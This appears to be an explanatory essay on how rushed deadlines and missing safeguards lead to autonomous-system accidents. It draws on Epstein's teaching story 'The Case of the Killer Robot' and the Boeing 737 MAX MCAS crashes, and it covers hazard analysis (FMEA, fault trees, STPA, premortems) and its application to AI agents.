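# How rushed deadlines and omitted safeguards make autonomous systems fail

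## The failure pattern, shown in an invented robot accident

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, flight software that moves an airliner's tail surfaces, trading programs that place their own orders, and AI agents that run commands on a company's computers. Some accidents with these systems follow a similar pattern. An organisation sets a date for putting the system into use, somebody drops a test or a protective device to meet the date, and the system later causes unintended harm. This pattern is hard to demonstrate because many rushed projects hurt nobody and some unhurried ones kill people.

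The computer scientist Richard Epstein put the whole pattern into one fictional story, *The Case of the Killer Robot*, which he wrote for teaching computer ethics and software engineering. It consists of seven newspaper articles, a journal article and a magazine interview. His copyright notice, on *About this site*, a page that accompanies a classroom edition, is dated 1989 and 1994. In the Online Ethics Center's *Introduction and Cast of Characters*, he says he invented the people and institutions, except for two universities and two computer scientists he mentions by name. Because Epstein chose both the causes and the ending, the story is not evidence of how often haste causes accidents. But readers can see the private e-mails and faked test results next to the accident, which investigators of real accidents rarely can.

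Real robots have killed and injured their operators. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 accident in which a hydraulic robot trapped a die-casting worker against a steel safety bar and killed him, three weeks after he had taken a one-week robotics course. Korean workplaces reported 369 robot-related accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

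### Epstein's story in order

A company named Silicon Techtronics is building the Robbie CX30, an "intelligent" industrial robot that its programmers adapt to each customer. The robotics division has lost money in all six years since it began, and the company will leave the business if the CX30 fails. The Online Ethics Center's *Developers of "Killer Robot" Worked Under Enormous Stress* gives an anonymous insider's account of what happens next. By June the project is six months late. Ray Johnson, the division chief, who comes from hardware manufacturing, tells the project manager, Sam Reynolds, to finish by 1 January or "heads would roll". A few days later, on 12 June, Johnson adds twenty programmers over Reynolds's objections. Most of them know nothing about robots, and they spend the next six months reading manuals. Johnson also tells the staff his "Ivory Snow Theory", which holds that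 robot software need not be purer than Ivory Snow, a soap product with a claimed purity of 99 and 44/100 per cent.

Randy Samuels, a programmer just out of university, writes the module that computes how the arm moves. He misreads a formula from robot dynamics, the physics that relates forces to motion. Three colleagues read the module in a code review, but the only reported objection concerns its speed, which has nothing to do with the accident. In the Online Ethics Center's *"Killer Robot" Programmer Was Prima Donna, Co-Workers Claim*, his co-workers recall that Samuels swore at the reviewers, walked out, and later adopted the faster method they recommended.

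The tester, Cindy Yardley, catches the fault when she runs the module and gets wrong results. Samuels writes back that he has checked the formula repeatedly and cannot find the problem. Epstein prints the later e-mails in *Silicon Techtronics Employee Admits Faking Software Tests*. Johnson asks Yardley to fake the results, and she runs a simulation instead of the real software and files its output as a successful test. A few days later the company ships the robot to the customer, Cybernetics Inc. It ships ten in all.

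Horace Gritty, a professor of interface design and one of the story's comic figures, reconstructs the accident of 17 May 1992 from police photographs and the system log. Epstein's *The Killer Robot Interface* gives the times. At 10:22:30 an error message appears on the console of the operator, Bart Matthews. It is green, which everywhere else on the console means normal operation, and it is silent, although every other error makes a sound. Matthews notices it at 10:24:05, when the arm is already moving violently. He tries the emergency abort, which takes six menu choices with the cursor keys, but number lock is on, so the keys type digits and no choice registers. At 10:24:45 the robot turns from an acid bath towards the console, where the layout of the work area leaves Matthews no way out. He opens one volume of the four-volume manual at the index entry for error messages. At 10:25:00 the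 robot reaches him. He tries the abort again with the same keys, and the arm strikes him.

The sequence lasts two and a half minutes, and Matthews is unaware of the error for the first 95 seconds. In the newspaper articles, the robot crushes him. Gritty insists that it decapitated him and that the authorities misled the press, and Epstein does not resolve the contradiction.

### Hazards, safeguards and deadline pressure

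The CX30 is an autonomous system with limited autonomy. Its operator orders it to move a part from the acid bath to the drying chamber, and the software plans the arm's movements without human approval. That is enough autonomy for the terms of safety engineering to apply.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The hazard in Epstein's story is an arm moving out of control within reach of a person, and the misread formula is a cause of that hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing the two, because an analyst who starts from one faulty part will tend to overlook other causes of the same hazard. A bad sensor or a mistaken command could also make the arm move out of control.

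Silicon Techtronics knew that the robot's arm could move violently and unpredictably. The Online Ethics Center's *Silicon Techtronics Promised To Deliver a Safe Robot* describes how a group of the programmer's defenders releases the company's contract with Cybernetics to the press. The contract lists this motion as exceptional condition 5.2.4.26, and requires the console to show a warning and the operator to enter a sequence of codes. The software triggers the warning correctly. The trouble lies in what the company did after it identified the hazard.

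A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard, catches it or limits its harm. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* uses a narrower definition, covering devices, systems and actions that interrupt the chain of events after something has gone wrong or reduce the consequences. The wider definition is more useful for software, where a code review or a test can remove a fault before the machine runs. An organisation can fail to build a safeguard, let it decay, or switch it off, as Uber did with the factory-fitted emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

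On paper, the CX30 had many safeguards: the review, the tests, the warning, the abort sequence, forty hours of operator training and a certification exam. But it had no independent safeguard, one that still works when the thing it guards against has failed. Under the strict definition for process engineers in AIChE's *Independent protection layer*, a layer is independent only if neither the initiating event nor any other layer can impair it, and its owner must also validate, maintain and audit it. The abort sequence fell far short of this standard. It worked only if Matthews saw the warning, understood it, and made six choices, starting from a main menu of twenty items whose submenus had up to twenty more. All of that depended on his training, which was one of the other layers.

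Johnson treats this sequence as the reason the faulty software does not matter. In an e-mail to Reynolds, he calls the user interface the fall-back and says the operator will be able to stop any motion at any time. He also concedes that the company has never specified how long stopping takes and will not find out in "crunch time". The contract promises only that the codes will halt the arm "long before" anyone is hurt. Gritty blames the interface, assuming that a successful abort would have stopped the arm in time, but nobody in the story has measured that.

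Real factories are set up differently. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, tells inspectors in its technical manual that operators should never be exposed to hazards while a robot runs in automatic mode. Fences and interlocked gates provide most of this protection. The manual also describes a limiting device, which works independently of the control program and stops the robot at the edge of a set space. Such a device would have stopped Robbie's arm short of the console whatever Samuels had done to the formula. The manual is much newer than Epstein's story, so it isn't a standard for judging the characters, but it shows how factories can use an independent safeguard.

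Deadline pressure comes from a fixed date, with a penalty for missing it, that leaves too little time for the planned work. Here the date is 1 January, the penalty is the closure of the division, and a project already six months late has about six months left. The staff of Silicon Techtronics would have faced the penalty for lateness, while an employee of another company faced the risk from an untested robot. OSHA also lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, but it uses the term more narrowly, for the urge to restart a stopped machine quickly and skip steps.

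### Unforeseeable, unexamined and accepted harm

People tend to call any unintended accident unforeseen, a word that covers three different situations. Harm is unforeseeable when no available method would have revealed it, unexamined when nobody looked for it, and accepted when somebody knew of it and tolerated it. The CX30's faults fall into these categories as follows.

| Fault | What people knew before delivery | Kind of harm |
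| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread formula in the arm software | Yardley had wrong results; Johnson had her hide them | Accepted |
| Unknown time to stop the arm | Johnson and Reynolds knew that nobody had specified it | Unexamined, by choice |
| Green, silent error message | Nobody in the story mentions it | Unexamined |
| Number lock blocks the abort menu | Nobody in the story mentions it | Unexamined |
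| No escape route from the console | The designers never considered that an operator might have to flee | Unexamined |
| About eight hours of training in place of forty | Trainers and operators knew that the hours were short | Shortfall accepted, consequences unexamined |

The formula is the clearest case. Through his lawyer, Reynolds says that he and others knew something was wrong with the arm software, and that Johnson released it because he thought the risk was small and further delay would be expensive. Johnson told Yardley that a second version would fix the problem in about six months. The danger was greater than he thought, because he was counting on an abort sequence that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. He relied on a slogan about soap instead of an estimate of the risk. In Epstein's *A Conversation with Dr. Harry Yoder*, a magazine interviews Yoder, an ethics professor,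 who contrasts this with methods that keep the likelihood of software failure within statistical limits. Yoder adds that a supplier may ship imperfect software only if it tells the customer about the faults it knows of, but nobody told Cybernetics.

The stopping time is the more interesting entry because it is a borderline case. Johnson did not know that the operator would be too slow, but he knew the question was open and decided not to find out. Skipped tests in real projects probably resemble this more often than they resemble Yardley's forgery.

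Everything in the table was foreseeable. In Epstein's *Software Engineer Challenges Authenticity of "Killer Robot" Software Tests*, the software engineer Wesley Silber finds that honest testing would have caught this particular software fault. He also points out that a large program has too many possible states for anyone to check them all, which is a serious argument that some software faults are unforeseeable. The interface faults would have taken even less testing to find. After the accident, the company supplied Gritty with a simulator that included the complete console, and an hour of asking operators to stop a runaway arm on it would probably have exposed the silent message and the number lock.

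Researchers disagree on how large the unforeseeable category is in general. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, observes that computers rarely break in the ordinary sense. Instead, they do something unsafe, and people often recognise it as unsafe only in retrospect. Yet Leveson and Thomas promise in their handbook that analysts can find early in development many "unknown unknowns" that used to surface only in operation. They developed the method they describe, but their claim still puts a burden on anyone who calls a harm unforeseeable to say which methods they tried.

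### Why the case has no single culprit

The prosecutor charges Samuels with manslaughter, but the experts in the story each blame something different. Gritty wants to charge the interface designer. Silber says the robot would never have killed Matthews if the code had been tested honestly. Yoder says Matthews would probably be alive if the programmer had understood physics. All of these explanations can be true together, because the accident required a bad formula, a hidden test result and an abort that Matthews could not complete. Correcting any one of these faults would have prevented his death.

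The same thing happens with the people:

- Samuels made the error, discouraged criticism and knew that his module gave wrong results. According to his lawyer, he handed it over in the usual way, expecting others to test it thoroughly.
- Yardley found the error, so for a moment the testing worked. She then hid it, because Johnson had told her that the robot was safe and that everyone in the division would otherwise lose their jobs.
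- Johnson ordered the forgery. He was himself under a threat from the chief executive, Michael Waterson, and he believed, or said he believed, that the operator could always stop the arm.
- Cybernetics let its operators work after about one day of training, when the contract required forty hours and a proper exam. Its employees considered the exam a joke. The company had no reason to suspect the software, but it could have held the supplier to the training clause, and OSHA's present advice is that the user should verify a robot's acceptance tests before the first start-up.

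Each of them relied on a safeguard that another had already weakened, so they could all let the robot through without believing it was dangerous. Samuels relied on the testers, Yardley on Johnson's word, and Johnson on the console, which depended on an operator whom nobody had trained for that error.

Yoder separates guilt, which he leaves to the courts, from responsibility, which he assigns to anyone whose actions helped to cause the death. In his view management and staff share responsibility, since a company and its employees can make each other worse. Leveson's paper offers an engineer's version with three levels of cause. The lowest level is the events, here an arm striking a man. The middle level is the conditions that produced the events, such as the software flaw and the confusing console. The highest level is systemic factors, which she says include production pressure and overreliance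 on protection systems. Prosecuting the programmer addresses only one condition on the middle level, so the company could repeat the other failures with another programmer.

### From the date to the harm

The accident can be described as a chain in which a deadline leads to a shortcut, the shortcut leaves a safeguard missing, and a triggering event then leads to harm. For the CX30, the deadline was 1 January and the shortcut was a forged test, which left the arm software without any real check. On 17 May, conditions set the arm oscillating, and Matthews died.

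Leveson would object to drawing this pattern as a chain of failures, because in many modern accidents the parts all work as their designers intended. The CX30 supports her point, since the number lock worked perfectly and the abort menu worked correctly as a menu. The chain is still a useful way to question an accident, provided that nobody assumes every link is present.

Some of the faults in Epstein's story would remain without the 1 January deadline. Reynolds had managed data-processing projects, and Waterson put him in charge of the robot project to save money. He chose the waterfall model, in which a team finishes each stage of development before starting the next, and rejected an early prototype that might have led to a better console. Yoder traces that choice to Reynolds's background, and the company fired an analyst, Jan Anderson, who had opposed it. Samuels's weak physics does not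 depend on the deadline either. A reader could conclude that the deadline explains why the company shipped a fault it knew about, but explains much less about why the fault existed or why Matthews could not stop the arm. Without e-mails like those in the story, it is even harder to prove that haste caused a real accident.

The other links can also break. A team with a fixed deadline can cut features and keep its tests, so that no safeguard goes missing. Johnson added twenty programmers to save time, which removed no safeguard and, as far as anyone in the story can tell, gained nothing. A safeguard can be missing for a long time before a trigger comes. The accident happened four and a half months after the deadline, and Epstein describes harm from only one of the ten robots. A trigger also need not end in harm. If the number lock had been off, Matthews might have stopped the arm soon after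 10:24, and the same deadline, forged test and formula would have left only an entry in the system log.

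## Finding the hazards before the release date is fixed

Silicon Techtronics had a delivery date for its robot before it had worked out what could make the arm move violently. Hazard analysis means listing a system's hazards, and the ways it could reach them, before the system goes into use. A team needs that list to know which safeguards to build and which tests to run, so if it fixes the release date first, it is guessing how long the work will take.

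Engineers have several methods for listing hazards, and each misses some. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed twice in five months, is a good example because investigators from several countries have published which questions its designers asked and which they did not.

### The 737 MAX and its automatic trim

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if that angle grows too large. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. MCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI, but it still counts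 as an autonomous system.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked. It activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

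On 29 October 2018 the left sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. Later in the flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew's last few corrections fell short and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. The same aircraft had behaved the same way a day earlier. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot riding in the cockpit on that earlier flight told the crew to switch off the electric trim, and they reached Jakarta safely. The captain's log entry mentioned the warnings but not that the crew had switched off the trim.

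On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right sensor's. This crew used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim, but the stabiliser had already made the aircraft nose-heavy, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight recorder data suggest that they turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after their next trim inputs. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the toll of the two crashes to 346.

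### Failure modes analysis and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the components. An engineer lists the ways each one can fail and the effect of each failure. An angle sensor, for example, can give no signal, a frozen signal, or a reading that is too low or too high. The method suits hardware because the parts can be counted and people know how they wear out. Listing the effects is harder, because the engineer has to know everything that uses the part. For example, a false high reading from the angle sensor could set off a stall warning on earlier 737s, but on the MAX it could also move the tail.

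Certification rules made that difference easier to miss. The MAX was a derivative, a new version of an approved type, for which the manufacturer examines the parts that change and the areas the change affects. The sensors fell outside both groups, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of a Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) by NASA and regulators from ten jurisdictions. Boeing had not altered the sensors, and nothing new acted on them. The reviewers recommended also examining the areas that affect a change.

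Leveson's point about parts that work as designed also counts against this method, since the MCAS software did what its specification called for once the sensor had failed. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) similarly criticizes breaking a system down into its functions, because doing so doesn't help an analyst notice functions that are missing or unsafe as designed.

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with a harm, asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same of each cause and joins the causes with gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, so the probabilities roughly add. An AND gate means every cause must occur, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high once in 100,000 flight hours. Software that acts on that sensor alone would misfire once in 100,000 hours. Software that acts only when two sensors both read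 high would misfire about once in ten billion hours, unless ice or a bad repair can affect both at once.

On such a fault tree, a single branch leads from the dive to one small sensor on the outside of the aircraft. JATR found that Boeing counted the right reaction from the crew as an adequate defence against a false activation. This amounts to adding an AND gate to the branch, because the sensor must fail and the pilots must then fail to respond. The analyst needs a probability that the pilots will fail to respond, and good estimates are scarce. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which found no method for estimating how likely people are to err when they operate a particular design.

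Hazard assessments can also go wrong by using numbers meant for another purpose. For one MCAS failure that Boeing rated "hazardous", the target probability was one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in ten thousand and still meet the target. In JATR's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure is meant to help engineers choose test flights and does not belong in this calculation.

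Boeing gave the milder rating "major" to a false activation in normal flight, which is what happened in both crashes. This rating describes a remote event that reduces control or adds to the crew's workload. In a passage of KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the aviation site AirInsight reprints, the Indonesian investigators concluded that the rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would react promptly, so that assumption also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the failure.

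### STPA in four steps

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on Leveson's view that an accident is a loss of control, whether or not a part has broken. Thomas (2020) says in *STPA Introduction* that the method can help analysts anticipate problems caused by software, human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned are unwilling to accept. In an airliner example from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, these include death or injury, damage to the aircraft, the cost of delays and damage to an airline's reputation. Listing delay alongside death means that a team that trades one against the other must do so in writing. The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the MAX, one hazard would be that the aircraft pitches towards the ground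 and the crew cannot hold it up. Finally, the analyst restates each hazard as a constraint, such as a rule that no automatic function may move the nose further than the crew can counter.

In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. On the MAX, the FAA stands above Boeing, Boeing and the airlines direct the crew through manuals and training, and the crew and MCAS both move the stabiliser. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of what it controls. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* links many accidents to a wrong process model. The diagram for the MAX would have had one line of feedback carrying the angle of attack to MCAS, and none showing the crew what MCAS was doing. Boeing sketched an MCAS indicator in 2012 but never built it, and it would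 have lit up only when MCAS failed to activate.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. The table shows the four kinds of answer for one action, MCAS moving the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

| Kind of unsafe control action | On the 737 MAX | Question for the designers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The angle is too high and MCAS does nothing | Can the crew fly safely without it? |
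| Given when it is unsafe | The angle is normal and MCAS pushes the nose down | What could make a normal angle look high? |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS pushes again before the pilots have fully corrected the last push | What if the pilots recover only part of the movement each time? |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | MCAS runs to its limit although the nose is already low | How far does the tail move before a surprised pilot reacts? |

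The answer to the first question was fairly reassuring. JATR's members flew high-speed turns in a simulator without MCAS and saw nothing unsafe, although their session was limited. The abandoned indicator would have covered only this mildest case.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask why a controller might issue each unsafe action, and why a correct action might not take effect. The analyst considers causes at this step, including the broken parts that a failure modes analysis would have found. They report that in comparisons STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and more. Since that is the developers' own claim, a team that has already done a failure modes analysis has no reason to discard it.

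### Which question would have exposed which fault

Engineers who ask what could make a normal angle look high will quickly think of a faulty sensor, and they don't need to guess how it will fail. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on Lion Air's aircraft, according to Indonesian findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the Ethiopian aircraft, the sensor's moving vane broke off after something hit it, most likely a bird, according to the NTSB, which complained that the Ethiopian investigators left this evidence out. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who checked designs on the FAA's behalf as an authorised representative had asked by e-mail whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on a single sensor. JATR found no voting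 between sensors, a standard way to catch a false reading.

MCAS began as a function for unusual high-speed turns. During flight tests Boeing found poor stall behaviour at low speed, and in March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from a limit usually given as 0.6 degrees in the original design. JATR gives the speed of movement as 0.27 degrees per second, so at the old limit MCAS would stop after a little over two seconds, before a pilot had time to react. At the new limit it would run for about nine seconds, which fits the nine-second and ten-second pushes on the flight recorders.

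Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only a little over one degree. The question in the table's last row is what happens if the pilot takes longer. Boeing already had part of the answer, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee concedes that Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about this, but calls its failure to do so inexcusable.

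The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. JATR found no studies supporting the figures. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and a NASA study of working airline pilots measured much longer times even for events the pilots expected.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, could counter it without exceptional skill, would trim away heavy control forces at once and would follow memorised procedures. To check this, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved by itself. They saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the other effects of a real sensor fault, which also shakes the captain's control column, as if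 the aircraft were about to stall, and sets off warnings that the two airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing said it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

STPA has its clearest advantage with this fault. Its diagram of commands and feedback shows the sensor feeding both MCAS and what the pilots see, which makes it visible that the false reading that starts the dive also confuses the pilots. The simulator tests left out the false reading, so they never showed the dive and the confusion together.

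Boeing concluded that several false activations of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. According to the House committee, an authorised representative raised doubts about repeated activation in 2016, and Boeing did not properly address them. On both accident flights, the crews reversed some of the trim movement, but in the end not enough of it.

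### Boeing's replies

Boeing generally answers that the aircraft complied with the rules, and the FAA has said the same. The assumptions about pilots matched FAA guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them on all its models. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, because a military tanker already had a version. JATR accepted part of this defence, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they treated the MAX as a derivative. But it also found that MCAS differed in important ways from the tanker's system, and that Boeing went against its own instructions for safe design by relying on pilots before trying to design the hazard out. The House committee concluded that if two aircraft of a compliant design can crash, the rules need repair.

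Investigators disagree about the pilots' role in the 2019 Ethiopian 737 MAX crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names only MCAS and its false input as the probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and proposed adding their handling of trim and engine thrust to the cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. French investigators also pointed to the crew. Neither they nor the NTSB disputes Boeing's part, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

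The NTSB's objection is less useful for hazard analysis than it seems, because a designer needs to know how many ordinary crews would recover, not just whether the best ones could. Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, so the Ethiopian pilots had more warning than Lion Air's, but they still died.

People inside Boeing had raised three of these questions, about reaction time, the single sensor and repeated activation, before any passenger flew on the aircraft, so not all of them depended on hindsight. JATR's members had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record a design it had already settled, and they could not identify a safety group independent of the design teams. STPA would probably have put the questions side by side on one sheet, but it would not have given anyone the power to delay the aircraft until someone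 answered them.

### A change of design reopens the analysis

Boeing analysed MCAS failures using Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. During flight tests, Revision D added the low-speed behaviour, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E in March 2017. The JATR reviewers saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis after Revision C. Boeing's reason was that the high-speed case was the critical one. The NTSB records that pilots did reassess the hazard in a motion simulator after the change and kept the rating. But they flew without the false warnings, as in the first assessment.

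The FAA was in a poor position to catch this. It received the hazard assessments at about the time it authorised its own certification flights, which JATR considered much too late to influence the design. Hours after Boeing's leaders approved the MCAS redesign, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the crew manual. Those officials did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a good deal of evidence of schedule and cost pressure on the programme. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its regression testing of the electronics, which reruns old tests after a change to see whether anything else has broken. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said staff also had to be thorough. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of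 the authorised representatives who answered reported "undue pressure".

For MCAS, the evidence suggests that cost mattered more than schedule. Meeting minutes from June 2013 show employees planning to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing trim function, because calling it new might require more certification work and pilot training. The committee's main findings cite no evidence that anyone dropped an MCAS analysis for lack of time. But both cost and schedule pressure discouraged employees from describing a change as new.

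A design change should therefore reopen the hazard analysis, and the schedule must leave time for that. On the MAX, the change that mattered was giving MCAS wider authority in new flight conditions. The analysis should also be reopened for a new data source, a new assumption about the operator, or a change to any component that supplies input to an unchanged part or uses its output. The review has to cover the whole loop, from sensor to software to person, because MCAS would have passed a check limited to the altered code.

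The plan should include time after testing to act on the results. Engineers test in order to find problems, which is how they found the low-speed stall problem. A plan with no room for another round of analysis works only if the tests find nothing. A release date announced before the first list of hazards exists should be provisional. Skipping the work can save little time compared with the delay caused by doing it late. By the time the House committee reported, the MAX had been out of service for 18 months, and the first two safety issues in FAA (2021), a review of the redesigned aircraft, were the single sensor and the repeated commands.

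None of the methods guarantees a complete list of hazards. In a premortem, a team imagines that the system has already failed and explains why, which can add causes they would not find from a diagram. A backup device can protect against some of the causes that nobody thinks of.

### Systems that learn their behaviour

MCAS had a few inputs and a short set of rules, so its designers could in principle have listed everything it would do. Nobody can do that for a system that learns its behaviour from data, such as the language model inside an AI agent. A failure modes analysis is of little use because the individual numbers in a model have no separate jobs that could fail. A fault tree can include the event "the model chooses the wrong action", but the analyst has no sound probability to assign to it. JATR faced a milder version of this problem. It warned that tools for complicated systems may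 not be enough for complex ones, in which a small cause can have a very large effect, and it classed an aircraft with its crew as complex.

The first three steps of STPA transfer best to AI systems because they start from a system's actions rather than its inner workings. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop might fail to pay a refund that is due, pay one to a fraudster, pay before the goods come back, or keep paying after the day's budget has run out. An analyst can list these failures without knowing how the model makes decisions, and can then ask what would prevent each one.

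The fourth step works least well, because nobody can list the reasons a model might make a payment. It is safer to assume that the model will at some point issue any command available to it, much as Boeing could have assumed that a sensor would at some point read high. The method is also of limited use when an agent has permission to run any command on a computer. Formally, such an agent has one control action, and the four questions about it have endless answers, so the analyst learns mainly that the permission is too broad.

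The rule about changes also applies to AI agents, where it matters more. Raising an agent's refund limit is like raising a stabiliser limit, and giving it a new database to read is like adding a sensor. Replacing the model changes the agent's behaviour everywhere at once, even if its instructions and permissions stay the same. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not get to choose when that happens, so it needs to have its list of unsafe actions ready, and time set aside to review it again, before the new version arrives.

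## Rehearsing a failure with invented cases

A premortem is a meeting in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. For an autonomous system, the team assumes that the product went into use and seriously hurt somebody. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions, popularized the idea among managers. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) blames many failures on people who keep their doubts to themselves during planning.

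The method is much less structured than STPA, which asks the same four questions about every command a system can issue. A premortem needs no diagram and takes an hour or two, so even a team with little time can hold one. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), AI developers do not yet widely use structured methods for analysing risks that have not occurred, although engineers in nuclear safety and flight control do.

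### How a team runs one

Klein's version has four steps:

1. The team hears the plan, and the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, including reasons they would normally find impolitic.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
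4. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, people who talk at length about what might go wrong can look disloyal, but in a premortem their assignment is to find faults. Klein describes a session in which a senior executive wrote that a project had "failed" because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the plan.

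Bettin, Steelman and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, added two steps to the premortem. Their team of six was designing a tablet that people with little computer experience could borrow from a library to reach a human tutor. After listing possible failures, the team wrote down solutions in the same session and marked the new ones. In two premortems lasting an hour and a half in total, they listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, and 15 of the solutions were new. The team also realised that it had worked only with library staff who were already keen on the project, and that it needed to design for staff who were not.

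People may be franker about problems if they know in advance that they will get to fix them. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI systems whose organisers thought that groups discussed misuse more openly because they knew a repair stage would follow. This is only one workshop, but announcing the repair stage in advance is easy to do.

Klein's wording covers any failed project, including one that finishes late. If a team under deadline pressure imagines a late finish, the obvious remedy is to cut some tests. A safety premortem should therefore start by imagining an injured person or a wrecked database, and the team should discuss missed deadlines in a separate meeting.

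### What the experiments measured

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. Collins, in *The premortem*, reports a narrower finding. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. If people give weaker reasons as they run out of strong ones, the gain in useful warnings could be much smaller. In Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre mortem*, the figure has since become a 30 per cent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, a claim about forecasting that the study doesn't support.

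Collins also summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, in which 178 university students, working under five conditions, assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Their confidence also rose the most after they thought of solutions. The drop is useful if the students began overconfident, and the rise is justified if their solutions would have worked, but confidence ratings don't show whether either is true.

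Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who judged a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords after a security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between people who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups, but such a small sample could easily miss a modest difference.

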